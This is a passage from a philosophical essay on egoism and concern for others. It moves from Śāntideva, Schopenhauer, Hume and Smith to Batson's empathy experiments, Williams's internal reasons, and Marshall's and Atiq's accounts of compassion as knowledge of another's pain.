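The Buddhist monk Śāntideva, whom tradition places at Nālandā in India in the eighth century, goes further than Parfit. His *Bodhicaryāvatāra* is a guide for the *bodhisattva*, a person who seeks awakening for the benefit of all sentient beings. Priest, Garfield and Jenkins (2014), in *The Śāntideva Passage*, translate the verses of its eighth chapter that compare one's own suffering with other people's. The verses contain at least three lines of argument:

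- Other people's suffering is suffering just as mine is. What is so special about me that I protect only myself?
- If I ignore your suffering because it doesn't hurt me, why do I protect my future body, whose suffering doesn't hurt me now? It is a fantasy to think that the later person will be me.
- A person is a series of events and a collection of parts, like an army, and such things are not real. So suffering has no owner, and we should relieve it "just because of being suffering".

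An egoist can answer the first two arguments by saying that her pain is special because it is hers, and that her link to her future self is real. As Priest and colleagues put it, if she drinks too much tonight, she and not her neighbour will have the hangover. The third argument challenges both answers, because its claim is that there is no one for the pain to belong to.

The third argument seems to rely on the metaphysics of the *Abhidharma*, a body of Buddhist philosophy in which persons and armies are useful fictions but momentary experiences, including pains, are ultimately real. But Śāntideva belonged to the *Madhyamaka* school, which holds that nothing is ultimately real. If we may ignore persons because they are real only by convention, we may also ignore suffering. Harris (2011), in *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?*, suggests that Śāntideva may have been arguing from premises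 that his opponents accepted.

Śāntideva may not have written these verses. Priest and colleagues report that the lines about ownerless suffering are missing from the oldest known version of the text, and that a later editor seems to have added them. The older version tells readers to protect other beings as the hand protects the foot, as parts of one world. Some scholars read the whole passage as instructions for meditation, meant to produce an attitude rather than prove it correct. But the argument is still worth assessing, whoever wrote it and for whatever purpose.

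### Why not care about nothing?

The third argument is meant to show that your pain and the stranger's matter equally, but it leaves open how much they matter. Harris presents a dilemma. If the everyday self is real enough to give you a reason to look after your future, you can also use it as a reason to put yourself first. If it is not, you may have no reason to care about anyone's future, including your own.

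| What you believe | Your pain tomorrow | The stranger's pain tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Being connected to your future self gives you a special reason | a special reason to prevent it | not settled |
| There are no special reasons, but suffering is bad whoever has it | a reason to prevent it | an equally strong reason |
| There are no special reasons, and no other reasons to prevent suffering | no reason | no reason |

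A person who moves from the first row to the second becomes impartial, while one who moves to the third becomes apathetic. Which way she should go depends on whether a stranger's suffering gives her any reason to act (step 3), not on the nature of the self. Perry could treat his own pain like anybody else's because he already believed that he had some reason to prevent a stranger's. These arguments may therefore take someone from step 3 to step 4, but they cannot take her to step 3, and an indifferent person who accepted them might only stop saving for her own retirement.

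Śāntideva saw the problem and replied that everyone agrees suffering should be prevented, so either all of it should be or none. Harris answers that people agree on this while believing that suffering happens to lasting persons. They also agree that people may put themselves first to some extent. If learning that there is no self discredits their belief that they may favor themselves, it may also discredit their belief that suffering should be prevented. Śāntideva needs a reason to reject the first belief and keep the second.

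The most direct reply is that the badness of suffering never depended on its having an owner. Siderits (2000), in *The Reality of Altruism*, defended Śāntideva against Paul Williams. Williams had argued that as long as there is any difference between me and Archibald I can still be selfish, and that to remove every difference would leave nobody to follow the bodhisattva's path. On Harris's account of the defence, Siderits reasons as follows:

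1. Persons are not ultimately real, but pains are.
2. So pains exist impersonally.
3. Either pain is bad impersonally, or no pain is ultimately bad.
4. It is absurd that no pain should be bad.
5. So impersonal pain is bad, and we should prevent it.

Siderits can also explain why we usually look after ourselves. Each of us is well placed to prevent gum disease in one particular mouth, so thinking of ourselves as lasting persons is a useful way to reduce pain. When this way of thinking no longer reduces pain, as when you keep the painkiller, we should no longer be guided by it.

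Harris doubts that the fourth step holds once we take the first seriously. He imagines a world in which suffering exists only as isolated flashes, unconnected with any other mental event, and says he has no intuition that anyone should prevent them. But an "ownerless" pain could be one that nobody feels, which Williams thought made no sense, or one with no owner who lasts over time. The second is much easier to imagine. A newborn baby has hardly any memories or plans that connect one day with the next, and few people think this makes its pain less bad. If it doesn't, pain can be bad without a lasting owner, and giving up the belief in lasting selves does not have to make us apathetic. This defends the second row of the table for those who already find it plausible that a baby's pain gives other people reasons. The indifferent agent, who does not, can agree that the pain is bad for the baby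 and remain indifferent.

A better argument applies to an egoist who thinks she exists only for a moment. As Priest and colleagues point out, nobody can prevent pain they are already feeling, so prevention is always for the sake of a later self. If that later self is someone else, an egoist who takes an aspirin is acting for another person. She must either stop taking aspirin or accept that one self's pain can give another self a reason to act.

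In *Altruism in the charnel ground* (2018), Harris discusses Susan Wolf's broader objection that Reductionism has no implications for what we should do. He thinks the objection probably succeeds against Parfit, but that Buddhists can answer it because they also hold that everything is impermanent and that ordinary life is unsatisfying. If attachment to a lasting self makes people miserable, they would have a reason to loosen it, but that alone would not give them a reason to care about the man on the station floor.

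### An egoist without a soul

Most Reductionists do not deny that persons exist, and an egoist can agree with them. Crisp has come to find egoism less secure than benevolence, but he sees no obvious reason why an egoist should change her mind if she accepts Hume's account of the self. Her experiences are connected to one another in ways that they are not connected to a stranger's. She can say that rationality requires her to make this connected series of experiences go as well as possible, and that she can care about it without having a soul. She can even insist on equal concern for every part of the series, near or distant in time.

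She does have to change what she says about division. If she still cares only about people who will be *her*, she should dread the operation as she dreads death. If she cares instead about whatever continues her series, she has reason to provide for two people who are not her, and who may soon have no such reason to care about each other. This second position is consistent, but she can no longer explain her special concern simply by saying that the pain will be hers.

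Crisp adds that if she went further and accepted that there are only moments of consciousness, what is good *for her* could only mean what is good for a subject that exists for a moment.

### Schopenhauer and the unity of all beings

Schopenhauer's belief that people are really one self avoids the danger of apathy because it extends our concern for ourselves to everyone. He set out this view in *The Basis of Morality*, a prize-competition essay that the Danish Royal Society of Sciences declined to approve in 1840.

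Schopenhauer looked for a truly moral motive, which *Mitleid, Metaphysics and Morality* (Mannion, 2019) describes as an incentive free from selfish concerns and at the opposite extreme from malice. He found only one, *Mitleid*, or compassion. To test this, he imagined two young men, Caius and Titus, who each plan to murder a rival in love and then hold back. Caius explains that he could not have willed his principle as a universal law. Titus says that when he had to think about his rival, he saw what was about to happen to him and pitied him too much to do it. Schopenhauer expected every reader to think Titus the better man.

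Schopenhauer then asked how another person's suffering could move Titus directly, as normally only his own would. He answered that Titus must in some way identify himself with his rival, so that the difference between them is "no longer absolute" (quoted in May, 2017, *Empathy and Intersubjectivity*). Schopenhauer thought this identification was correct. Following Kant, he held that space and time belong only to the way things appear to us. We count things as many by their places in space and time, so he concluded that what lies behind the appearances is one. He called it *will* and thought it was the same in every living thing. An egoist who believed this would have much the same reason to call the ambulance for the man on the floor as for herself, and would have to count his pain equally with her own.

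The metaphysics is hard to accept. Even if Kant was right about space and time, it would not follow that reality behind the appearances is a single thing, because counting might not apply to it. The older verses of the *Bodhicaryāvatāra* have a similar problem. A hand protects a foot because both belong to one working body, and Priest and colleagues object that a group of people is not obviously a body of that kind.

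May also argues that if the sufferer is really you, helping him begins to look like self-interest. He doubts that people who feel for others lose track of who is who. In his example, John sees a man with a spider in his hair. If John thinks he is looking in a mirror, he will slap at his own head, but if he knows it is someone else, he will call out a warning. People who offer help in experiments on empathy show no such confusion. Schopenhauer could reply that John and the man are separate only in appearance and one in reality. But even then, John calls out because he believes that someone else has a spider in his hair, so the unity does not seem to be needed to explain his concern.

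Mark Johnston has recently defended a view that keeps some of Schopenhauer's conclusion without his metaphysics. As May reports it, a good person undergoes "a kind of death of the self" and comes to regard himself as just one more human being, though one he has a special responsibility to look after. Johnston adds that someone who really lived this way would survive his own death, because he would live on wherever there were interests to care for. May asks us to imagine a callous grandmother who achieves this through meditation and suddenly loves everybody as much as herself. She may have changed so much that her family think the woman they knew is gone. Even if she has survived, her story describes what it would be like to have equal concern for everyone. Someone still callous could understand it fully and see no reason to become like her.

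## Sympathy as a source of concern, and its limits

Most passengers who stop for the man on the station floor see his face and feel sorry for him, without having any opinion about the boundary between persons. Schopenhauer thought that only a hidden unity of all beings could explain such compassion. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosophers David Hume and Adam Smith explained it by the ordinary workings of the imagination. Both then had to deal with the fact that we feel much more for some people than for others.

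### Hume on how feelings spread

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume divided the contents of the mind into *impressions*, such as a pain or a fit of anger, and *ideas*, which are fainter copies of them. He thought that an impression and its idea differ only in liveliness. In the section *Of the love of fame*, he used this to explain *sympathy*, by which he meant catching any feeling from another person, cheerfulness as well as distress. At the station, it would work like this:

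1. You see the man's grey face and hear him groan, and you infer that he is in pain, much as you infer fire from smoke.
2. You now have an idea of pain, which you take to be his.
3. You are always vividly aware of yourself, and some of this vividness passes to your idea of anything related to you.
4. The man resembles you, as all human beings do, and he is lying a few feet away, so your idea of his pain becomes livelier.
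5. If it becomes lively enough, it turns into an impression, and you feel distress yourself.

Hume supported the last step by pointing out that people can make themselves ill by dwelling on an illness. He thought that the imagination produces emotions even more easily.

By itself, sharing someone's distress only makes you distressed too, and you could relieve that by walking away. Hume therefore needed to explain why you would want to help. He thought that strong sympathy with someone's misery brings benevolence, a desire for that person to be better off, while faint sympathy may bring only contempt. This seems true to life, since people often pass a beggar with distaste but feel differently once he has told them what happened to him.

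Sympathy that works this way will be partial, because the liveliness comes from the other person's relation to you. Hume said that we sympathize more readily with our relatives, with people nearby, and with those who share our manners or language. He used this to explain why a gentleman who has lost his money may prefer to do menial work far from home. Contempt hurts him more at home, where the people who look down on him are both his family and his neighbours, than abroad, where his neighbours are strangers and his family are far away. By the same reasoning, the agony of a stranger in another country will hardly trouble you, even if you know all about it.

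Hume saw that variation in our sympathy was a difficulty for anyone who bases morality on it, because our moral judgements don't vary as much. You may feel more affection for your own hard-working servant than for Marcus Brutus, the Roman hero, without concluding that your servant is the better man. Hume's answer was that we learn to judge character from a *general point of view*, which we reach by setting aside our own position and sympathizing with the people whom the person's character affects. He compared this to judging the beauty of a face, which gives you less pleasure from twenty paces away even though you don't think it has changed.

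Hume admitted that this correction is often superficial. Experience teaches us a way of correcting our feelings, he wrote, "or at least, of correcting our language", when the feelings will not change. So you might say, from the general point of view, that a famine abroad is worse than a neighbour's broken leg, but still be more upset by the leg.

The general point of view also doesn't require anyone to care about everybody equally. Hume thought that we judge a man's character by looking at the narrow circle in which he moves, and approve of him if he is good to the people in it. We don't expect his generosity to reach much further. Hume also thought that human beings have no love of mankind merely as such. On this account, an impartial judge can approve of a partial person. That fits common sense well, but it doesn't support step 4, the claim that a stranger's suffering gives you as much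 reason to act as your own.

### Smith's earthquake

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith made sympathy depend more on imagining oneself in another person's position than on catching a feeling. In a passage that May quotes, he writes that by imagination "we enter as it were into his body". This is why you can blush for a guest who has no idea how rude he is being, or pity a man who has lost his reason and is laughing, though neither feels what you would feel in his place. Smith could therefore ask whether someone's feelings suit his situation, which is hard to do if sympathy merely copies them. He thought we also learn to look at our own conduct this way, through the eyes of an imagined *impartial spectator* who is well informed and has no stake in the outcome.

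Smith supposed that an earthquake had swallowed the empire of China, and asked how it would affect a humane man in Europe who knew nobody there. The man would express his sorrow, reflect on how precarious life is, and might speculate about the effect on European trade. Then he would go back to his business or his pleasures as if nothing had happened. He would lie awake tonight if he were going to lose his little finger tomorrow, but he would sleep soundly after the ruin of a hundred million people, provided he never saw them.

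Smith went on to ask whether the man would let the hundred million die to save his finger, and answered that the world had never produced such a villain. If our feelings are so selfish, he reasoned, something else must restrain us. He called it reason, principle, conscience, "the man within", who reminds us that we are only one of the multitude and no better than anyone else in it. Adam Smith's Lost Legacy (2014), a blog about Smith, complains that a modern commentator stopped at the first half of the passage. It quotes the end, where Smith says that what moves us at such moments is not love of our neighbour or of mankind but a stronger love, of what is honourable and noble and of "the grandeur, and dignity, and superiority of our own characters".

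If the man spares a hundred million people for the sake of his own dignity, he looks rather like what Ewing called a prig. Smith's defenders can answer that letting them die would be beneath his dignity only if their lives already mattered. His pride would then explain why he acts on the judgement that he should spare them, and the value of their lives would make that judgement correct. But in that case sympathy no longer supplies the reason, since he feels almost nothing for them.

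The man in the example would also be sacrificing other people's lives to save his finger, which is different from failing to help them. Smith held that nobody may injure another person for his own benefit, even if his gain would exceed the other's loss. He was much less demanding about concern for others. He dismissed the "whining and melancholy moralists" who reproach us for being happy while others are miserable. For every person in misery, he thought, there are twenty in tolerable circumstances, and grieving over people we cannot help only makes us miserable too.

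### Taking Elaine's place

Hume and Smith assumed that sympathy leads us to care about other people for their own sake. Psychological egoists think it never does. One traditional argument for egoism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to ideas in Plato, compares all desire to hunger. According to this argument, a hungry person wants food only for the satisfaction of eating it, and you want another person's pain to stop only for the satisfaction you will get when it does. But many desires are unlike hunger. For example, a parent who saves so that her children will be comfortable after her death knows she will not be there to enjoy their comfort.

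People might still help because helping makes them feel better, a possibility Batson set out to test in his experiments. In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) defend the *empathy-altruism hypothesis*, which holds that feeling empathy for someone in need produces a motive whose ultimate goal is to benefit that person. Batson uses "empathy" to mean warm, compassionate feelings for the other person, and distinguishes it from *personal distress*, which is being upset or alarmed oneself.

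In the first experiment, which Batson and colleagues published in 1981, each student watched what she believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, doing a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals. It was really a recording, and Elaine was acting. After two trials, Elaine explained that a childhood accident had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The assistant then wondered whether the observer might take Elaine's place.

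The experimenters varied two things. Some students had read a questionnaire which showed that Elaine's values and interests were much like their own, which was meant to increase their empathy, and others had read one which showed that she was very different. Some could leave at once if they refused to help, while others would have to watch eight more trials. If people help only to end their own discomfort, those who can easily leave should leave, however much empathy they feel. The percentages who agreed to take the shocks were:

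| | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| High empathy (Elaine similar) | 91 | 82 |
| Low empathy (Elaine different) | 18 | 64 |

The students who felt little in common with Elaine behaved as the egoist predicts. Most helped when they would otherwise have had to keep watching, and most left when they could. Those who felt more for her helped whether or not they could leave. Each group had only eleven women, so one person's choice changes a group's helping rate by nine percentage points. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* reports that further experiments with other victims and other ways of escaping produced the same pattern.

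The pattern did not hold when Batson's team told students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful". Even those who reported a good deal of empathy then tended to leave if they could. We would expect this if they did care about the other person, but less than they cared about themselves. The result fits the empathy-altruism hypothesis, but it doesn't support the hope that sympathy alone can lead to equal concern.

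### The egoist's other explanations

The egoist replies that leaving the room would not have ended the students' distress, just as you would go on thinking about your mother if you left her in trouble. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily people expected to put the victim out of their minds. Those who felt empathy still tended to help even when they expected to forget the victim.

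People who felt empathy might instead have helped so that they could feel pleased with themselves. But when Batson measured their mood, it depended on whether the victim still needed help, regardless of whether they had provided it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this counts against the idea that they were after that reward.

Fear of what others will think has been harder to rule out as a motive for helping. In 1986 Fultz and colleagues gave students notes from "Janet", a lonely first-year student far from home, and asked how much time they would spend with her. Some students tried to imagine how Janet felt, and others tried to read her notes objectively. For half of all the students, the experimenters used sealed envelopes and promised that nobody, including Janet, would find out if they refused. The students who had imagined Janet's feelings offered more time than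 those who had read objectively, whether or not their answers were secret.

That experiment had 32 participants, and another in the same paper had 22. McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024), in *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation*, repeated the test with 280 undergraduates. Neither the instructions nor the secrecy significantly changed how much help people offered. Those who reported more empathy did offer more, but this is weaker evidence, since kind people may both feel more and help more without the feeling causing the help. The instructions may be part of the reason the experiment found no significant effect. A 2020 meta-analysis found that asking people to imagine someone's feelings does not reliably increase their empathy compared with giving them no instructions, while asking them to be objective reduces it.

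A recent Japanese experiment seems to favour the egoist. Yamamoto and Hashimoto (2026) gave 100 undergraduates 500 yen each to divide with a stranger. Some heard that the stranger had just lost most of his participation fee in a lottery. When the stranger would learn their room number and how much they had given, students gave an average of 318 yen to one who had lost money and 192 to one who had not. When he would not find out, they gave 210 yen to the unlucky stranger and 229 to the other, so his bad luck made no real difference. Yet the students said they felt no more empathy for the unlucky stranger than for the other, so the experiment may not have tested the effects of empathy. Students whom nobody could judge also still gave away more than 200 of their 500 yen.

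Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed in 1997 that people help when they feel "at one" with the victim, so that their concern is in a way still for themselves. They had people represent their relationship with someone in need by choosing among pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees, and found that the overlap predicted willingness to help better than empathy did. But they had asked people what they would do in an imaginary case. When Batson's group ran similar tests with people who believed the need was real, the effect of empathy reappeared. Choosing two overlapping circles is also very different from believing that you and the other person are the same individual.

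Some egoistic explanations remain. Someone who expects God to punish callousness has a selfish reason to help even in secret. According to the encyclopedia's entry on empirical approaches, nobody has tested this explanation systematically. The entry also raises the possibility that people help because they want to follow a rule, such as a rule of fairness or a custom of their community, which would be neither an egoistic nor an altruistic motive. If people help for this reason, egoism would be false, and Batson's hypothesis might be false too.

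Some of the evidence for concern comes from young children. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that children of eighteen months will cross a room to pick up a clothes peg that an adult has dropped, even if they have to leave a new toy. Rewarding them seems to make them less willing to help again. They may have learned to help because adults smiled at them for it, but a desire learned that way can still be a desire for someone else's good. It is reasonable to believe that many people sometimes care about others for their own sake, at least a little. The experiments leave it uncertain how often empathy produces this concern.

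### One child or millions

Concern that depends on feeling may also go to the wrong people. In an experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007), people who had just earned five dollars for completing a survey could give some of it to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Adding the statistics to Rokia's story reduced the average gift to $1.43.

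The *identifiable victim effect* is the tendency to give more to one identified person than to many described by statistics. It became a standard example of how poorly sympathy responds to the number of people suffering, but the effect now looks much weaker than it did. Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis (2016) found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and the help people gave, though the effect was larger when the victim was a single poor child shown in a photograph. When Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) recruited about a thousand people to repeat an earlier experiment, those who read about one child gave no more than those who read the statistics.

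Even the original result is weaker evidence against sympathy than it seems. Five dollars buys the same amount of food whichever letter prompted the gift, so someone who cared equally about every hungry child might give the same amount to either. A better test is whether people give more when the same money would save more lives. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov (2005) told people in Israel that a treatment costing 1.5 million shekels would save either one sick child or eight. People offered more to save the one child, if they knew who the child was. Majumder and colleagues (2024) failed to reproduce this result too. But a donor who offers the same amount to save one child as to save eight is still not counting each child equally, so the failure to replicate doesn't show that sympathy grows with the number of people in need.

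The evidence that we favour people like ourselves is stronger. The experiment with Elaine relied on this tendency, since the students felt more for her when she shared their interests. In a study by Dennis Krebs (1975), people who watched someone undergo a painful experience showed more physical signs of arousal if they thought he resembled them, and they were readier to help him even when this left them worse off. Grit Hein and colleagues (2010) found that football fans would accept painful shocks to spare a supporter of their own club more often than to spare a supporter of a rival. A meta-analysis of 212 results from cooperation experiments by Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014) found a moderate bias, with people treating members of their own group better than outsiders by about a third of a standard deviation. Many of these groups had only just been made up by the experimenters. Hume's account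 predicts all of these findings, because it holds that resemblance makes our idea of another person's feeling livelier.

### Being moved and having a reason

Hardly anyone believes that you have less reason to call the ambulance if the man supports a rival club, or none if you are too tired to feel anything. Yet both would follow if sympathy gave you your reason to help. Piper (1991), in *Impartiality, Compassion, and Modal Imagination*, describes a "primitively self-centered" way of seeing other people, on which their experiences are important only so far as they move you. Someone who sees people this way need not be selfish, and may be easily moved. Her mistake, according to Piper, is to think that an event is significant because it moves her, when we ordinarily suppose that it moves us because it is significant.

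Piper thinks that real compassion already includes a kind of impartiality. To feel compassion, you must imagine what another person is going through, which you have not experienced, and give his state and your own the attention each deserves. If she is right, favouring people of your own kind is a failure of compassion, and we can criticise it by compassion's own standard. But this criticism works only if the other person's pain deserves a certain response whether or not he gets it. Sympathy would then be a way of noticing that his pain matters, or of responding to it, and something else would have to explain why it matters.

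Hume would not have accepted this, because he thought that reason compares ideas and discovers facts but cannot tell us what to care about. A belief can be false because it represents something, but a passion, in his view, represents nothing. He wrote that your anger no more refers to anything else than your being thirsty or over five feet tall does. So a passion can be unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief, or if you act on it by means that won't work. He therefore held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger.

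Hume's next example, which gets less attention, is that it is not contrary to reason to choose your own total ruin to prevent the least uneasiness of a person wholly unknown to you. His theory therefore doesn't support egoism, since it makes looking after yourself no more rational than looking after the man on the floor. But Hume also cannot call the indifferent agent unreasonable, since she has no false beliefs and catches the train she meant to catch.

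### Williams and the reasons within reach

Bernard Williams developed this line of thought in "Internal and External Reasons" (1979). He defended the view that a person has a reason to do something only if she could reach it by sound deliberation from the motives she already has. He called these *internal* reasons. An *external* reason would be one that she had whatever her motives were. His argument runs roughly like this:

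1. If something is a reason for a person to act, it must be possible for her to act for that reason, so that the reason explains what she does.
2. Nothing can explain her action unless it engages with something that motivates her.
3. If a supposed reason engages with none of her present motives, it could move her only if she came to believe that it was a reason.
4. For that belief to be one she reached by reasoning correctly, her reasoning would have to start from some motive she already had.
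5. So if no sound reasoning leads from her motives to the act, she has no reason to do it.

Williams's example was Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character whose family insists that he has a reason to join the army because all his ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. On Williams's view, the family's claim is false if nothing Owen cares about would lead him to join.

On this view, a person's reasons can still differ from what she happens to want. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix tonic with petrol, which he thinks is gin. Williams says he has no reason to drink the mixture, because he would not want to if he knew the facts. Williams also counted many things as motives, including loyalties and patterns of emotional reaction, and he thought that imagination could be part of deliberation. So a passenger who steps around the suffering man without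 a thought, but who would be horrified if she stopped to picture what he was feeling, has a reason to help him now. If Batson is even partly right, most of us would react as she would, so most of us have the reason that step 3 describes. But if we are more strongly moved to help people who are near us or like us, our reasons to help them may be stronger too, unless we also care about being fair.

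The indifferent agent has no such motive to start from. Williams thought we could still criticize people like her. He discussed a man who treats his wife badly and doesn't care, and allowed that we may call him ungrateful, selfish or brutal, and say that it would be better if he were nicer. But if nothing in the man's motives would lead him to change, Williams thought we may not say that he has a reason to change. Williams suspected that people who insist on saying so are bluffing.

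### Whether reasons depend on motives

Korsgaard replied to Williams in "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986) that his conclusion depends on what counts as sound deliberation. She accepted that a reason must be able to move a rational person. But if every rational agent must follow certain principles, whatever she wants, then deliberation could lead anyone to help the man, and the reason to help him would be internal to everybody. Williams's argument doesn't rule out such principles, but it does mean that someone has to find them. The Kantian attempts to derive concern for others from the mere fact of acting have gaps at the step from oneself to other people.

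John McDowell questioned step 4. In "Might There Be External Reasons?" (1995), he pointed out that people may come to appreciate a reason without deliberating their way to it. A listener who finds nothing to like in twelve-tone music may come to love it after long exposure. No argument from his earlier tastes led him to this, but he may be right to think that he now hears something that was there all along. A good upbringing may do the same for our sense of other people's claims on us. The comparison shows that a reason may exist even if no argument could bring someone to accept it. It doesn't show that there is anything to appreciate in the music or in other people's claims, since people can also acquire worthless tastes.

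Parfit and T. M. Scanlon think that many reasons do not depend on our motives, and they deny that explaining an act and counting in favour of it are so closely connected. The man's pain could explain why the indifferent agent stopped, since it would do so if she did stop because he was in pain. Williams therefore needs the stronger claim that a reason must be able to explain her action given the motives she has now. Parfit would say that this claim is what is in dispute. He also thought that his example of a man who does not care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays counted against Williams's view.

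Scanlon and Parfit can also challenge Williams's petrol example. He allows us to correct a person's false beliefs before we ask what reasons she has, so they can ask why we may not also correct her lack of concern. Williams answered that anyone with any aims has an interest in getting the facts right, whereas helping strangers serves only some people's aims. This is a real difference, so Scanlon and Parfit have to accept that the requirement to care about others doesn't come from the agent's aims, and rest it on the judgement that agony matters whoever has it. This judgement won't persuade the indifferent agent, and they don't intend it to. They claim that she is failing to respond to a reason, as a person with no sense of danger fails to respond to a reason to be afraid.

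Williams would ask what it adds to tell her that she has a reason to help, once we have told her that the man is in agony and that she is callous. It adds that she has got something wrong. On both views, nearly everybody else has a reason to help. A nurse at the end of a double shift may feel nothing when she looks at the man, but she still has a reason to call the ambulance. On Parfit's view, the reason is that the man is in pain. On Williams's view, it is that she cares about being the sort of person who would call.

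## Whether indifference is a failure to know another person

Parfit says that an indifferent person fails to respond to a reason, but she can deny that there is any such reason. If she sees a man lying on a station floor with a kidney stone, she can't so easily deny that he is in pain. She had a kidney stone herself last year and could tell the ambulance crew what he is going through. Some philosophers argue that she still doesn't know his pain, much as someone who has read every guidebook to Naples but never been there doesn't know Naples. If they are right, she is mistaken about an ordinary, non-moral fact about him.

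### Compassion as a kind of perception

Colin Marshall developed this idea in *Compassionate Moral Realism* (2018). He models it on John Locke's theory of perception, in which your idea of a ball's roundness resembles something in the ball. Marshall thinks compassion resembles its object too. The man wants his pain to stop, and if the sight of him pains you, you want the same thing.

Marshall calls the relation *being in touch*. On his definition, which Lerner (2019) sets out in a review of *Compassionate Moral Realism*, you are in touch with a property of a thing if:

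1. the thing has the property,
2. you have a representation of the thing in which it is present to you in experience, and
3. that representation reveals the property to you.

The last condition excludes some odd cases. For example, a woman might see colours only at the tip of her nose. When she looks at a red rose, it seems colourless to her, but the tip of her nose happens to be the same shade of red. She sees both the rose and that shade of red, but she is not in touch with the redness of the rose.

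Marshall thinks being in touch is valuable in itself and information cannot replace it. His example is Leila, who is blind. In one version she knows a studio's layout and can picture it accurately, and in another she perceives the room by echolocation. Marshall would rather be the Leila who echolocates if all he wanted was a full grasp of the world around him.

He then describes two walkers who find a wombat with its leg in a steel trap. The sight pains Rahman, who moves to help, while Rupert steps back and watches with cool curiosity. Marshall holds that Rahman is in touch with the wombat's pain and Rupert is not. To explain how Rahman's feeling can reveal the wombat's pain, Marshall borrows the theory that pain is a kind of command. As Blanchard (2021) puts it in another review, *Colin Marshall, Compassionate Moral Realism*, the wombat's pain and Rahman's compassion both amount to "Stop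 this!", where "this" is the state of the wombat's leg. Anyone who has taken in that command has some motive to obey it. Marshall calls people *well-functioning* if they act on each feeling in proportion to its strength. Among such people, then, only the compassionate are in touch with the suffering of others.

Marshall therefore proposes that something is objectively bad if anyone in touch with it would feel averse to it. Blanchard illustrates the contrast with raw kale. Disgust is no more accurate a response to the kale than pleasure, but the kale's temperature determines whether someone who thinks it is hot is mistaken. On Marshall's view, pain is like the temperature, and a sadist who enjoys the wombat's struggles has misperceived them.

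Commands are neither true nor false, so it is unclear how "Stop this!" could accurately represent anything. Marshall replies that we can assess a command for truth once it forms part of a description, such as a description of what you must do to heed the wombat's pain. Lerner thinks this reply would also apply to Ruphurt, a third walker in Marshall's book, who feels excruciating pain in his own healthy leg when he sees the wombat. Marshall treats him like the woman with the red nose. But if Rahman may add a description to his feeling, so may Ruphurt: *this is what it is like for the wombat*. Ruphurt would then know the wombat's pain more fully than Rahman does, yet want only to get rid of his own pain.

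Compassion may not resemble suffering closely. Lerner cites studies finding that the feelings that lead people to help are often slightly pleasant, and a 2016 brain-imaging study that found little overlap between feeling pain and seeing others in pain. Marshall could answer that compassion and pain need to share an aim, ending the pain, rather than feel alike. That seems the better version of his view, though it makes compassion less like seeing a shape and more like taking someone's side.

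### Atiq's argument

Atiq doesn't claim that compassion gives anyone accurate perception of another's pain. He begins with *knowledge by acquaintance*, Bertrand Russell's term for the knowledge we have of things by being directly aware of them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Being directly aware of something, such as a colour or a headache, is a way of knowing it, and it is different from believing truths about it.
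2. Someone who is suffering is directly aware of a particular pain and of a felt aversion to that pain.
3. Nothing in how a pain or an aversion feels marks it as belonging to one person rather than another.
4. So anyone who was directly aware of another person's pain and aversion would feel averse to that pain, and would have some motive to end it.
5. So someone with no such motive lacks a kind of knowledge of the other's suffering.
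6. Nobody is ever directly aware of another's suffering, but *empathic distress*, the unpleasant feeling we have on another's behalf, approximates that awareness.
7. A person who feels this distress can relieve the other's pain or turn away. If she turns away, she gives up the nearest thing to knowledge she has because it is hard to bear.
8. So someone with *intellectual courage*, who holds on to knowledge even when it is uncomfortable, will help.

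The first premise has support independent of ethics. Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen any. She seems to learn something when she first sees red, and acquaintance would explain what she learns. Atiq wants premises like this because of the people he hopes to convince. Hardly anyone really doubts that the external world exists, but some people think morality is a con and pride themselves on not falling for it. They will suspect that philosophers invented inherently prescriptive moral facts so that they could condemn such people, but they have no reason to suspect that a theory of what Mary learns was invented for that reason.

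To support premise 3, Atiq asks us to imagine two people who share part of a brain and have the very same headache, each feeling it as her own. Krista and Tatiana, conjoined twins whose brains are connected by a band of neural tissue, come close to this. When one is hurt, both cry. After a fall while sledging, however, Krista said that she had felt her sister's pain but that it hadn't hurt her. Atiq suspects that she felt a milder pain, or that the link between them did not carry the whole feeling, but he isn't sure what to make of the case.

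Premise 4 is safe because the aversion is already part of what the observer would be aware of, but that also limits what the premise can show. If you were directly aware of a smoker's craving, you would want a cigarette, yet nobody concludes that non-smokers are overlooking a reason to smoke. The indifferent agent can say the same about the man on the floor: she would want his pain to stop if she felt it, but she doesn't feel it. To answer her, Atiq would have to say that aversion to agony is correct in a way that a craving for nicotine is not. That may well be true, but it is a claim about what is worth wanting, and he had hoped to avoid making one.

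It may also seem strange to blame her callousness on the lack of something that nobody can have. Atiq replies that what is impossible can explain what actually happens. Sam might fail to win the Fields Medal in mathematics because the proposition he spent years on cannot be proved. But if everyone lacks direct knowledge of other people's pain, that lack cannot distinguish the indifferent agent from the passenger who stops, and only intellectual courage can.

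### The torturer and the nurse

A skilled torturer needs to know how his victim feels. Marshall can accept this, because he thinks a cold sociopath could have all the information a compassionate person has, just as Leila can know the studio's layout without perceiving it. On his view, the torturer would still not be in touch with the pain he causes.

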